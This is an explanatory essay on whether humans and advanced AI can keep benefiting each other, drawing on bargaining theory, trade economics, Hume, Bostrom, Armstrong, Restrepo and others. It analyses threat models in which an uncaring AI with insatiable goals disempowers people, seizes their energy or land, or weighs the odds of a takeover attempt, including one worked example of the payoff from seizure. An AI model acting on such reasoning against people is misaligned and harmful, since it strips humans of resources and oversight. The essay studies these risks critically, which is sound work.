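# Whether humans and advanced AI can go on benefiting each other, and what follows if they cannot

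## The argument and the terms it uses

People and AI systems currently benefit each other. People supply the labour, chips, electricity and institutions that AI systems depend on, and the systems write, program, translate and analyse for people. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both partners a *mutualism*. An open question in the literature on AI risk is whether a mutualism between humans and AI could last once AI surpasses human abilities. One five-step argument in that literature leads to a bleak answer.

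1. Humans and AI systems now benefit each other.
2. As AI improves, it becomes able to get whatever humans supply more cheaply without them.
3. Humans can still harm it, for instance by switching it off or by building a rival to it.
4. An AI that does not care about humans then finds only costs in them.
5. Its reason to cooperate with humans therefore gives way to a reason to exclude them, disempower them or remove them.

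Hardly anyone disputes the starting point, at least as a statement about people on average. Much of the argument depends on step 2, a forecast about technology and prices. The word "cheaply" matters there because people could remain able to do useful work for an AI and still be replaced, if feeding and housing them costs more than running machines that do the same job. Step 4 applies only to an AI that gives no weight to human welfare, so someone who expects AI systems to care about people can accept the earlier steps and stop there.

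A lack of benefit is not enough to support the last step. Most people gain nothing from a stranger on another continent, but they don't want to be rid of him. An AI would need a reason to act against people, which step 3 is meant to provide. But people who can harm an AI also have something to bargain with, which could give the AI a reason to keep them content. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) also separates two claims that the five steps combine. The first is that the mutualism ends once an AI neither needs people nor cares about them, and the second is that people then end up worse off than they were before AI. The mutualism could end without leaving anyone worse off than before AI if the AI could get all it wanted without interfering with anything people have.

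Mohseni reads the preferences of AI systems as a summary of what those systems reliably do, without claiming that they have an inner life. Words such as "want" and "reason" have a similarly limited meaning here. The argument requires only that AI systems act as if they pursue goals, and that these goals can differ from the ones their developers intended.

### A baker and a supermarket

Most of the terms in this debate come from bargaining theory and can be explained with an ordinary commercial example. A baker earns 3,000 euros a month from her own shop. A supermarket opens across the road and takes half her customers, so she would now earn 1,500 if she kept the shop open. The manager offers her 2,000 a month to close it and run the supermarket's bread counter, and she accepts. The store takes in 100,000 a month with her at the counter, compared with the 95,000 it would take in without her,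 so the manager comes out 3,000 ahead after paying her.

Nobody forced the baker into this deal, and both sides prefer it to no deal, but she is still 1,000 euros a month worse off than if the supermarket had never opened. Her *no-interaction baseline*, how well off she would be if the other party did not exist, is 3,000 euros. Her *disagreement point*, what she gets if the two fail to reach an agreement, is 1,500. Bargaining protects her only against falling below her disagreement point. A mutualism, in the strict sense, leaves both parties better off than each would be without the other, so the baker and the supermarket do not have one.

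For humans, the no-interaction baseline is their situation before AI. Their disagreement point is whatever they would have if cooperation with AI systems broke down, which need not involve a war. An AI that outbid people for land, energy and materials would lower their disagreement point, just as the supermarket lowered the baker's only by competing for her customers. The baseline is not a standard of fairness, since someone who thinks the baker deserves a share of the supermarket's profits would ask for more than 3,000. Mohseni adopts the pre-AI baseline because the hope for mutualism presupposes it, and does not claim that it is the right measure of a good outcome.

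The store can produce 95 per cent of its full output without the baker, a fraction called its *independence*. The missing 5 per cent is worth 5,000 euros, so the manager would in principle pay up to that much to keep her, and she might have got more than her old income by bargaining harder. Suppose the manager installs automatic ovens and independence rises to 98 per cent. The baker now adds only 2,000 euros, and the manager would not pay her enough to return her to her baseline. At 99 per cent she adds 1,000 euros, less than she could earn alone, so no wage would benefit both of them.

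Her *leverage* is what she can withhold from the store or the costs she can impose on it. Her work is one source of it. She might also persuade the town council to restrict the store's deliveries. A restriction costing 2,000 a month would get the attention of a manager with a single shop, but the owner of a chain with a thousand branches would barely notice it. This kind of leverage depends on the size of the other party, so the same threat becomes weaker as that party grows.

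The store's own staff may bake better than the baker does and still leave the bread to her, because they would have to give up more valuable work to make it. She then has a *comparative advantage* in baking, meaning that she can do it at a lower opportunity cost. If the manager promises her 2,000 a month for life while the automatic ovens are already on order, she has little reason to believe him, because she will have no way to make him keep his word once they arrive. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. The weaker party may then prefer to act while it still has some leverage.

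None of this applies to a manager who is fond of the baker and counts her income as a good in itself. He might pay her 3,000 even when the ovens have made her work worthless. The counterpart in an AI is *alignment*, used here in the narrow sense of care, meaning the weight that the AI's own aims give to what is good for humans, apart from anything humans can do for it or to it. A *misaligned AI* is one that pursues aims its developers and users do not want. An AI can be obedient without caring about humans in general, because it might do exactly what one company wants and give no weight to anyone outside that company. How much the manager must care about the baker for her to be protected depends on what else he wants the money for. If he wants a comfortable living, her wage costs him little once he has one. If he wants as many branches as possible, every euro he pays her is one he can't spend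 on the next branch. An *insatiable goal* is one that more resources always serve, like his goal of opening branches.

The comparison is awkward because people made AI systems, whereas the baker did not make the supermarket. Mohseni deals with this by defining the AI's baseline as what it could produce with all resources and no further human contribution, and by setting aside who built it. That is the right choice for an argument about incentives, because having been made by people gives an AI no reason to treat them well unless its aims include gratitude or something like it.

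### Two questions about benefit

In step 1, "benefit" covers both humans benefiting an AI and an AI benefiting humans, and one may still be possible when the other is not. A *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than humans at practically every task, might be able to cure most diseases but have no use for anything people could offer it. A much weaker system might depend entirely on people and do them no good.

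Most of the debate in the risk literature is about whether humans can still benefit an AI. The earlier work that Mohseni surveys covers whether humans and AIs would fight, what happens to wages once machines can do every task, and whether states and economies would go on serving people whose labour they no longer need. In much of this work, people stop being useful. It is usually assumed, without argument, that a very capable AI could help people if it were inclined to.

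The claim that "an AI benefits humans" needs more scrutiny, because it can mean that the AI has the power to help, that it has a reason to help, or that it leaves people better off overall. The supermarket can sell the baker cheaper groceries, and it has a reason to, since it profits from the sale. But even if she saves 200 euros a month on food, she is still 800 euros a month worse off than before it opened. The store therefore benefits her in the first two senses, even though it has made her poorer overall.

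### Hume, Licklider and Bostrom

The idea behind the argument appears in *Of Justice*, a section of Hume's 1751 *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. Hume wanted to show that rules of justice and property exist because they are useful, so he imagined conditions in which they would stop being useful. People would not divide goods into mine and yours if nature gave everyone more than enough, or need contracts if everyone cared for others as for themselves. He then imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans, so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist or make humans feel their resentment. Hume thought humans would owe these creatures gentle treatment out of humanity, but would not be bound by justice towards them. The creatures would hold their possessions only by human permission, and human "compassion and kindness" would be "the only check" on what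 humans did to them.

In the vocabulary above, the creatures have no leverage and must rely on care. The AI argument puts humans in their position. Hume's examples suggest that he did not think kindness a very dependable check. He wrote that animals are plainly in this situation. He also wrote that Europeans' superiority over the native peoples they colonised had tempted them to imagine that they stood in the same relation to those peoples as to animals, and that they had thrown off the restraints of both justice and humanity. He treated women as an exception because, although men had the bodily force to keep them in subjection, women could commonly break up the men's alliance through social skill and charm.

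Hume's case differs from the modern one in two ways. His creatures cannot hurt anybody, so nothing in his case corresponds to step 3. They also remain useful, since they obey and hand over whatever their masters want, and the natural result is servitude. An AI that had machines for every purpose would have no use for servants. Hume's thought experiment therefore supports the claim that the weak lose their rights, but not the claim that the strong would want the weak gone.

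In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) gave a hopeful account of the relationship. He compared it to that between the fig tree, which cannot reproduce without the insect that pollinates it, and the insect, which depends on the tree for food. He expected people to set goals, form hypotheses and judge results while computers did the routine work that prepares the way for decisions. In 1957 he recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, for example by finding information or plotting graphs.

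But Licklider did not expect the partnership to last. He wrote that symbiosis was "probably not the ultimate paradigm", because machines might come to outdo the human brain in most of its functions, and he was willing to concede them dominance in the distant future. Before that would come a "fairly long interim" of close cooperation, in which people would supply the goals "at least in the early years". Going by an Air Force study group's estimate, he allowed about 15 years for using the symbiosis once people had developed it, but added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He also observed that in some large automated systems the remaining operators mainly did what had proved infeasible to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". He was describing a dependence on people that runs out over time, which is step 2. He drew no alarming conclusion from this and focused on how to make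 the interim productive.

The argument's hostile ending comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he argued that a superintelligence could have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to eliminate threats to itself and its goals. *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (Agar, 2016) quotes his next sentence: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." These are separate motives, and Bostrom was surer of the second. The argument's five steps include the claim that people are potential threats (step 3), but not that they are physical resources. The resource motive would give an AI a reason to act against people even if they had become as harmless as Hume's creatures, so showing that a superintelligence would have nothing to fear from humans would answer only the first motive.

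Agar's own objection is to step 4. He grants that if a superintelligence formed the goal of driving humanity extinct, people could probably do little to stop it. But he argues that Bostrom's scenarios support only this conditional claim and give no reason to think that progress in AI is likely to produce a system with such a goal. This point seems correct, and it also applies to the five steps, which describe what an uncaring AI would do but don't establish how likely one is. Agar's case for optimism has held up less well. He expected machines to gain agency, the ability to form plans about the world and carry them out, gradually, and he thought this would be ample protection. His example of a capable machine with little agency was IBM's Watson, which could win a television quiz in 2011 but could not plan a trip. Later systems carry out long tasks on their own.

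### Three hopes that the relationship will last

People who expect humans and AI to stay on good terms disagree about why. Mohseni groups their views by what is supposed to sustain the relationship and attributes each view to named people.

Some expect AI to keep needing people, in effect rejecting step 2. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that most people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at every task, because the supply of AI is limited. But he allows that if energy can be turned into computing, it could be profitable to starve humans to make more AI. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson stresses that when people are indispensable, they "retain bargaining power in labor markets and in political decision-making". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, sees a lasting human advantage in the fact that people care about other people.

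Others expect AI to remain subordinate or bound by law, however capable it becomes. The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks AI systems will be subservient because humans set their goals. This assumes that the systems will really have the goals humans give them, which is a claim about alignment. The economist Robin Hanson relies on law instead of shared values, so his position is meant to work even for AIs whose values differ from ours. He argues that if all parties accept a common legal order, humans can live on retirement income from what they own, even if they can no longer sell their labor.

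The remaining hope is that AI will care about humans. Mohseni sides with this hope, and treats the appeals to need, subordination and law as attempts to use mutualism in place of alignment. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argues that an AI will replace humans unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby. Stuart Russell, also a computer scientist, proposes a machine whose objective is to satisfy human preferences and which is uncertain what those preferences are. He argues that such a machine "will defer to human control actions". On his account, a machine with the right objective and enough uncertainty about its content would let people correct it, even without maternal feeling.

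## Whether a more capable AI would still gain from trade with humans

Step 2 of the argument predicts that AI will become able to get whatever humans supply more cheaply by other means. This does not follow from AI being better than people at every task because, as economists point out, a party who is worse at everything can still be worth trading with. But that depends on conditions that usually hold between people or between countries and may not hold between people and an AI.

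A party has an *absolute advantage* at a task if it can do the task with fewer resources than the other party, and a *comparative advantage* if it gives up less of other goods to do it. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, uses the economist David Ricardo's original example. England needs 220 hours to produce one unit each of cloth and wine, and Portugal needs 170. Portugal is quicker at both, but the two countries can still produce more in total if Portugal concentrates on wine and England on cloth.

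The same arithmetic applies to an AI. Suppose it runs on identical racks of chips, each of which can be used either to make scientific discoveries or to steer a robot that repairs servers.

| In one hour | Discoveries | Or repairs | What one repair costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unit | 1,000 | 10 | 100 discoveries |
| Human | 1 | 1 | 1 discovery |

The AI is better at both jobs, but each repair takes it six minutes, in which it could have made 100 discoveries. The human takes an hour to make a repair and could have made only one discovery in that time. Suppose the AI gives the human 40 discoveries for each repair. The human then ends the hour with 40 discoveries instead of the one he would have made alone, and the AI gives up 40 discoveries for the repair instead of 100. Any rate between 1 and 100 discoveries per repair leaves both of them better off, and they settle the exact rate by bargaining.

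### Copies, chips and energy

The AI gains from this trade only because it has too few units to do everything itself. Suppose it can copy itself onto another unit, and running that unit for an hour uses resources worth 5 discoveries. The new unit makes 10 repairs in that hour, so each repair uses resources worth half a discovery. The human won't accept less than one discovery per repair, because he could make a discovery himself in the time a repair takes him. The AI therefore no longer gains from trading with him.

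But an AI with a goal it could never fully satisfy would keep adding units until it ran out of something they need, because each unit makes 1,000 discoveries an hour and uses resources worth only 5. After that, every hour a unit spent on repairs would again mean 1,000 fewer discoveries, so the human would be worth hiring again.

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) argues that humans can keep well-paid work because computing power used for one job is unavailable for another. In his example, an hour-long medical appointment is worth $200 with a human doctor and $1,000 with an AI doctor, but the computing power the AI needs would produce $2,000 if used for electrical engineering. Using it for medicine would therefore produce $1,000 less, so the appointment goes to the human, who has nothing nearly as valuable to do with the hour. Readers objected that Smith had failed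 to imagine how cheap computing would become. He replied that his argument holds however abundant computing becomes, because a richer society finds more uses for AI, and all of these uses compete for it.

This reply works only if the AI never runs out of valuable uses for its units. An AI that wanted a fixed number of discoveries would eventually have idle units, which could make repairs while giving up almost no other work. People therefore stay employed only if the AI's goals are insatiable, although such goals are dangerous in most other parts of the argument.

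In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein imagine an AI that values only discovering prime numbers, of which there are infinitely many. It is better than people at everything required to build and maintain itself, but it can't look for primes during the time it spends steering robots around its server racks. It may therefore do better to hire people to look after the servers in exchange for something it can provide with little effort, such as the formula for a vaccine. Salib and Goldstein also point out that an AI could trade with people for resources, which requires no human skill, but only until it has the resources it wants. After that, people would need to offer labour that the AI still found worth trading for.

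On their account, this kind of trade could continue however intelligent the AI becomes, provided two conditions hold. The AI must remain short of some resource that human workers use little of, and diverting a bit more of that resource from its main task must still set that task back substantially. Unlike energy, AI chips meet the first condition, since nobody needs them to stay alive.

Suppose the AI's scarce resource is energy, and the energy needed to keep the worker alive for each hour he works could instead run a fifth of a unit for that hour. A fifth of a unit makes 2 repairs in an hour, while the worker makes 1. His repair is worth at most 100 discoveries to the AI and the energy he needs is worth 200, so the AI would not pay him a wage he could live on. This is true even though he still has a comparative advantage in repairs, since he gives up only one discovery for each repair he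 makes.

The worker in the example is no better off if the AI improves at its main task. If a unit becomes ten times better at discovery, his repair becomes worth 1,000 discoveries, but the energy he uses becomes worth 2,000. When energy is the scarce input, the outcome depends on how many repairs each side can make with the same amount of it, which is a matter of absolute advantage. His work would be worth the energy he uses only if he needed less than a tenth of a unit's energy.

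The fifth is an invented figure, and nobody knows the real one for machines that don't exist yet. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, puts the consumption of a human body at 100 watts. A person who works eight hours a day also has to eat for the other sixteen, so each hour of work takes 300 watt-hours. Growing and cooking the food, heating a home and raising the next generation of workers would add a lot more.

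Salib and Goldstein accept this limit. They write that an AI short of energy would maintain its own servers and would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power production and "let humans starve in the dark". Smith makes the same exception and gives examples of markets moving a vital resource away from people who live beside it. Farming corporations use most of the water in the Colorado River, which has sometimes left nearby households short, and growing cash crops probably worsened a famine that killed millions of people in India in the late 1800s.

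The case for lasting trade depends heavily on which resource runs out first. Smith thinks it could well be chips. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be making computing power expensive. This is good evidence about the past, but some of that cost is engineering, and an AI that is better than people at every task is also better at designing chip factories. An AI that is short of chips would also have a strong reason to work on the shortage. I don't expect chips to remain the bottleneck forever, though they might for long enough to matter.

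Smith's other answer is that governments would stop AI from taking the energy people need. He gave this much more prominence when he reposted the essay in 2026, writing that the real economic danger is AI using up the land and energy, and that readers could take the essay as a case for some legal limit on data centres. A legal limit would work as well as a natural one, provided somebody can enforce it. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to the original essay, the technology writer Steve Newman objected that this replaces an economic argument with a political one. He hopes that societies would not let people starve, but he sees that as very different from claiming that economics guarantees them work.

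Smith also assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits, and he lists an AI that successfully demands to own itself as a separate worry. His essay is mostly about how people would divide work between themselves and their machines, whereas the five-step argument is about an AI that pursues its own aims. The essay therefore gives less support to lasting mutualism than its title suggests.

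### Overheads and substitutes

Trading also takes time. In the example, having a worker make a repair saves a unit six minutes of work. If the AI needs more than six minutes of a unit's time to find a worker, explain the job, answer questions and check the result, it does better to make the repair itself, even if the worker asks for almost nothing. Newman expects this to be common, because an AI could finish many jobs in less time than it takes to describe them to a person.

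Mistakes can be just as expensive. Newman notes that most jobs use valuable inputs, and that an AI may make a better product from the same inputs than a human would. Suppose the worker ruins one in every hundred servers he opens, and replacing a server costs as much as ten hours of a unit's time, or 10,000 discoveries. His mistakes then lose the AI an average of 100 discoveries per repair, and it gains nothing from hiring him at any wage.

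Neither problem has to rule out trade. An AI could explain a routine job once and have it done a million times, and it could leave the explaining to a simpler program on cheaper chips. Firms similarly put a supervisor between the director and the cleaners. But a program capable of supervising a human repairer may also be capable of steering a repair robot. If it can steer the robot on a chip too weak for making discoveries, the AI gives up no discoveries by using that chip, and the human has to compete with the robot on price.

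This is also a difficulty for the prime-number AI. Salib and Goldstein compare human labor with the AI's own valuable computing time, but those aren't the only options. Trade theory is about what a given set of parties should do for each other. It doesn't cover whether one of them could build a third party that needs fewer resources than either. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) raise this objection in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AI. They write that the hope of survival through trade assumes that AIs lack the will or the opportunity to eliminate humans and replace them with a better trading partner. People already do something like this when they clear a forest, with the animals in it, to build houses.

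In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the broader claim that a superintelligence would find humans a hindrance in almost everything. They point to chess, where a human working with an AI beats a human alone but loses to an AI alone. They also note that doctors who combine their own judgement with an AI's often diagnose less accurately than the AI by itself.

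These examples are a weaker reply to Smith than they seem. They show that an AI does worse when a human joins it in the same task, but Smith's doctor works separately from the AI. He sees patients so that the computing power can go into engineering, and this division of labor would still work even if human help always made an AI's own work worse.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger argument about substitutes. They argue that an AI would not need humans for their different perspective, because a superintelligence could design artificial minds that differ from one another far more than humans do and use much less energy. The same reasoning applies to repairs or any other service. They conclude that an AI would keep humanity around only if humans were the best way to satisfy one of its preferences. This is too strong as a general rule, since the worker in the example is worth hiring without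 being the best at anything. But it is nearly true for an AI that is short of energy and can build any workers it likes, because humans would then have to provide more per unit of energy than anything it could build in their place to be worth keeping.

Even a very capable AI may need a long time to design robots that work as reliably as people, and then to manufacture, power and repair them. Until then, people can be worth paying, although the AI would already have a reason to work on replacing them.

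### Taking instead of trading

So far the AI has respected the worker's ownership of his labour and his energy. Suppose it no longer has to. At a price of 40 discoveries per repair, the AI gains 60 from every hour of trade. If it takes the worker's energy instead, it loses those 60 but runs another fifth of a unit, which makes 200 discoveries an hour, so it gains 140 more per hour than it would by trading. Even if it has to forgo 14,000 discoveries once to seize the energy, it makes up the loss in 100 hours.

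Armstrong's *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives a similar example with hamburgers and cat videos. A person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either, while the AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, he saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules he spent on one. It gains more from trading with him than from leaving him alone, but it would gain far more from having his energy. The larger its absolute advantage, the more it loses by letting him use the energy himself.

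Armstrong calculates that if the person can make a hundred videos a day and the world lasts only one day, the AI would attempt a seizure even with a one in fifty thousand chance of success. At those odds the attempt yields one video on average, so the figure holds only if the AI loses practically nothing by failing. If a failed attempt ends the trade, the AI loses savings worth 50 videos and needs a chance of about one in a thousand, which is still alarmingly low. The chance would have to be much higher if people also switched the AI off after it failed, and Armstrong acknowledges that an AI would hold back if it expected to lose more than it gained over the long run.

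He concludes that comparative advantage leads an AI to trade with people who already have some other protection, but gives no security to people who don't. This seems right to me, because the theory covers whether trade is better than leaving each other alone, not whether it is better than theft.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* finds the missing assumption in Ricardo's own model, which is that England and Portugal can each refuse to trade, and so trade only if each does at least as well as it would alone. In the essay's example, a dictator of England conquers Portugal and orders its people to make wine or cloth. He would still divide the work efficiently, but whether the Portuguese were better or worse off would depend entirely on what he wanted for them. An AI with such power could go on using human labour long after people had stopped benefiting from the arrangement. The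 relationship would then be productive but not a mutualism, much like the servitude of Hume's defenceless creatures.

Armstrong discusses why countries trade with weaker neighbours that they could probably conquer. Hardly any country is better than another at everything, let alone by a factor of hundreds. Most of what a conqueror would gain is people and infrastructure, which war destroys and which take years to bring under control. Governments also dislike risk and have to persuade their own citizens to fight. An AI might also dislike risk, but it would have much less reason to value a human workforce and might have no citizens to persuade.

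Colonial history is a less comforting comparison because the gap in power was large. Yudkowsky uses it to show that trade theory does not imply Europeans would do best by trading peacefully with Native Americans and leaving them their land. The horses essay corrects him slightly by noting that Ricardo's model does imply Europeans could get richer through peaceful trade, though they could get richer still by taking the land. In practice colonists did both, and the profit they made buying furs from Native Americans did not stop them from occupying their land.

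Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that even without using force, a much smarter AI could respect everyone's property and still leave people with almost nothing, by talking them into a series of bad trades or selling them something addictive. In Ricardo's example, the countries know what cloth and wine are worth to them. People who rely on an AI to tell them what a deal is worth lack this protection, so their consent would be poor evidence that they had gained.

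Salib and Goldstein propose to prevent seizure by giving AIs enforceable rights to make contracts and own property, so that a long series of trades becomes worth more to an AI than taking people's property once. But peace would then depend on continuing gains from trade. They say that if people had nothing left to offer, the rights would provide no safety and an AI would do best to seize what people own.

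### The comparison with ants

People who doubt that an AI would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. The AI researcher Katja Grace (2023) thinks this comparison underrates ants, which could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, carry glue into cracks, chase other insects off crops and sniff out explosives. Humans could get very little of this by force, since killing ants yields only some dirt and a few crumbs.

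Grace estimates that 5 dollars a day should be enough to hire a million ants, since they eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs around 3 dollars if they accept sugar. She guesses from how fast a colony of meat ants strips a carcass that a colony could move about 70 grams a day, enough to clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria. Human cleaners charge about 35 dollars an hour, and sweeping floors is one of the jobs where ants have the smallest advantage.

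Grace argues that people don't trade with ants because they can't tell ants what they want or make them understand that they would be paid. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. People and AI systems can already talk to each other, so they would not face this communication barrier. Grace also argues that people would not have to understand all of an AI's ideas to trade with it, just as an ant would need to understand very little to accept honey in exchange for leaving the house.

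This is a good reply to anyone who infers that humans would be useless just because they would be weak. But communication isn't enough for trade. People own dogs and horses, even though they communicate with them well enough to get skilled work from them. Beekeepers take honey with even less communication and leave sugar syrup in its place. Humans treat some of these animals well and others badly, but they don't ask any of them to agree to terms. The dictator has the same relationship with the Portuguese, and language alone would not prevent an AI from having it with people.

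Ants can also get into places that people can't reach, and nobody has yet built a cheap machine that does the same. People would eventually have no comparable ability to offer AI. Grace concedes that AI will probably come to do everything humans do, and that people will at some point be less useful to AI than ants would be to people if ants and people could talk. She even wonders whether an AI would want to trade with ants for longer than with humans.

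Her last argument is that an AI could become very powerful well before it can do every job, and people might keep a number of niche uses in the meantime. Salib and Goldstein expect something similar, because robots could remain clumsier than human hands at some delicate tasks and training data for certain jobs may be hard to get. They also speculate that AIs trained on human writing might prefer to have people do certain things. They do not expect people to stay ahead in physical work overall for very long, but they can imagine a world where AI is far better at most things and people still do a "random-seeming set of jobs" more efficiently.

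One of Grace's trades would be possible even if humans had no useful skills, because they would only have to get out of the way. If ants could understand the offer, people would gladly put honey in the garden to avoid having to poison them. An AI might likewise pay people to leave land it wanted, as long as paying them cost less than removing them. People who accepted would be better off than if they had refused, but worse off than if the AI had never wanted the land, so they could accept every offer and still end up below their no-interaction baseline. The AI would also have a reason to look for a cheaper way to end the nuisance, since that is all it would be paying for.

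### The comparison with horses

Horses are a closer match in one important way, because people could communicate with them, valued their work and replaced them anyway. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite figures from the economic historian Gregory Clark showing that the number of working horses in Britain peaked at 3.25 million in 1901. By 1924, after the internal combustion engine had spread, there were fewer than two million. Clark notes that there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that wage was too low to pay for the horse's feed, let alone for breeding the next generation.

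The horse is another example of a worker who can't earn its keep, though its keep is hay rather than electricity. Yudkowsky concludes more generally that comparative advantage is calculated on the assumption that everyone's labour goes on existing. Smith accepts the comparison but disagrees about what became scarce. Feed got cheaper over time, he writes, and horses lost out because people found better uses for city stables and for the time spent looking after the animals. If he is right, cheap food would not be enough to protect people from the same fate, because they also need land and many other things that an AI could outbid them for.

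The number of working horses in Britain peaked in 1901, when the country had had steam engines for well over a century and railways for about seventy years. Somebody in 1900 could have pointed to that record as proof that machines create work for horses. Smith makes a similar argument from human wages, noting that the median American earned about 50 per cent more in 2022 than in 1974, after decades of automation. The figure shows that the machines of that period did not make people poorer on the whole, but it is weak evidence about the effects of a machine that does everything people do.

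Some economic arguments suggest that people would fare better than horses. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people can specialise and trade with AI because they are far from perfect substitutes for it. It also expects the human owners of AI to spend much of their gains on things that people can produce. But its author agrees with a critic that comparative advantage guarantees that people will have work, not that the work will feed them. Another essay there, *On comparative advantage and AGI*, observes that people still keep some horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. It argues that there might be new jobs for humans too, but that no economic law ensures there will be enough of them or that they will pay a decent wage.

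The horses essay objects to comparing people to horses, because horses never traded with anybody. Their owners decided where they worked, whether they bred and when they died, and no horse could turn down an offer. So the collapse in their numbers can't be a failure of comparative advantage, which never applied to them. I think this is correct, but whether people would resemble horses still depends on whether they could turn down an AI's offer and live on what they have.

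Unlike horses, people at present own property, including the power stations, the land and the AI systems themselves. Those who own enough could retire on it, as Hanson hopes. People who own nothing but their labour would need a share of other people's property. Property protects any of them only as long as the AI respects their ownership, or depends on them too much to ignore it.

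## How far AI can come to do without people

An AI can be very capable and still depend on people. *Capability* is how well it does its tasks, and *independence* is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without anything humans supply. If the supermarket doubled both what it earns with the baker and what it could earn without her, it would be twice as capable but just as dependent on her. An AI could progress from school mathematics to open research problems and still stop working soon after the staff of its power station left.

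People do much of the research that improves AI systems, maintain the software and hardware, make the chips, keep the electricity on, and do the physical work of building and repairing data centres. They also provide legal standing, because an AI can't own a building or sign an electricity contract and has to operate through a company that can.

Most of these inputs are essential, so the least replaceable one matters more than the average. An AI that could provide five of the six inputs by itself, but not chips, would still run down without people as its chips failed. Its independence might be nearly complete over a few days but would be close to zero over twenty years, so any estimate of independence needs to specify a period.

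### What the economic models assume

Step 2 of the argument is about cost as well as ability. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models what happens to the value of human work as machines learn to do it. He assumes that machines will become able to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing, which is how he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the total amount of computing will keep growing without limit.

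He then distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts, can stay at the same level while the rest of the economy grows. If people alone did any kind of bottleneck work, the economy would run short of it, because the supply of human labour stays roughly fixed while computing grows. Machines therefore end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

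A worker is then worth the computing he saves. If a machine needs 20 units of computing to do an hour of his job, and each unit could produce a dollar's worth of something else, no employer would pay him more than 20 dollars an hour, however rich the economy became. Workers in supplementary jobs earn less than the equivalent limit, because machines would take those jobs too if wages reached it. Workers still earn wages, but their share of total income shrinks towards zero.

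In Restrepo's account, an economy without people would produce nothing until machines can do all the bottleneck work, because until then computing and labour multiply each other. After that, their contributions add together. With 1,000 units of computing, the economy produces 1,020 dollars an hour with the worker from the example and 1,000 without him, so it is about 98 per cent independent of him. With a million units, it is 99.998 per cent independent. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in the AGI world "we would not be missed".

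Restrepo is more optimistic about wages. He argues that workers could always set up a zone without AI and live there as before, so their combined wages can't end up lower than they were before AI. Life in this zone is the no-interaction baseline. But he assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources, and concedes that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for other finite inputs. Smith makes much the same exception for energy. Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy, and says that even if it didn't, people's combined income from wages and from owning such resources would still rise. This again depends on people keeping what they own.

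Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, leave open whether machines will ever be able to do everything. They divide work into very small tasks and rank the tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Adding up a spreadsheet ranks low, and walking over uneven ground ranks high even though people find it easy. As technology improves, machines can do tasks higher in the ranking. The economy needs all the tasks, so doing more of one can't fully make up for a lack of another.

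In this model, automation raises wages at first, because machines make the economy more productive while people are still scarce. Later it lowers them, because workers crowd into the few tasks machines can't do. With ten times as much capital as labour, people stop being scarce once machines can do about 91 per cent of the tasks. In one example with this ratio, total wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of the tasks, and soon afterwards fall by about 85 per cent.

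In Korinek and Suh's model, long-run wages depend on the hardest tasks. If there is a limit to how difficult the tasks people can do are, machines reach it in finite time, and wages collapse to what an equivalent amount of capital earns. If there is no limit and enough very hard tasks remain, wages can rise forever. Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of automation that leaves some hard tasks to people. Wages collapse in this case too, but recover once the economy has accumulated enough capital to make labor scarce again.

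If every task in an economy is essential, the economy can't produce anything without people until machines can do all of them, so even automating 99 per cent of the tasks would not make it independent. But an AI pursuing its own goals would need fewer tasks done than a human economy does. Restrepo lists feeding and sheltering people among the likely bottlenecks, and an AI that didn't care about people could leave that out. Such an AI might therefore become independent well before machines could do everything that people do.

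In an earlier paper, *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), Restrepo and the economist Daron Acemoglu argued more hopefully that innovation creates new tasks for people while machines take over old ones. Mohseni accepts that AI may keep depending on people if this continues. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs only recombine old elementary tasks. Writing instructions for an AI was a new job, for instance, but it consists of defining a goal, writing, reading and deciding whether to try again. A machine that could do each of these could do the job.

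These forecasts differ because they make different assumptions about whether machines will eventually be able to do all essential work with a practical amount of computing. Restrepo (2025) assumes they will, and Korinek and Suh work out both cases. New tasks protect people only if machines learn them more slowly than they appear. Korinek and Suh expect a limit because the human brain has finite computing power. That is a good reason to think machines could in principle do whatever brains do, but it isn't a basis for predicting when.

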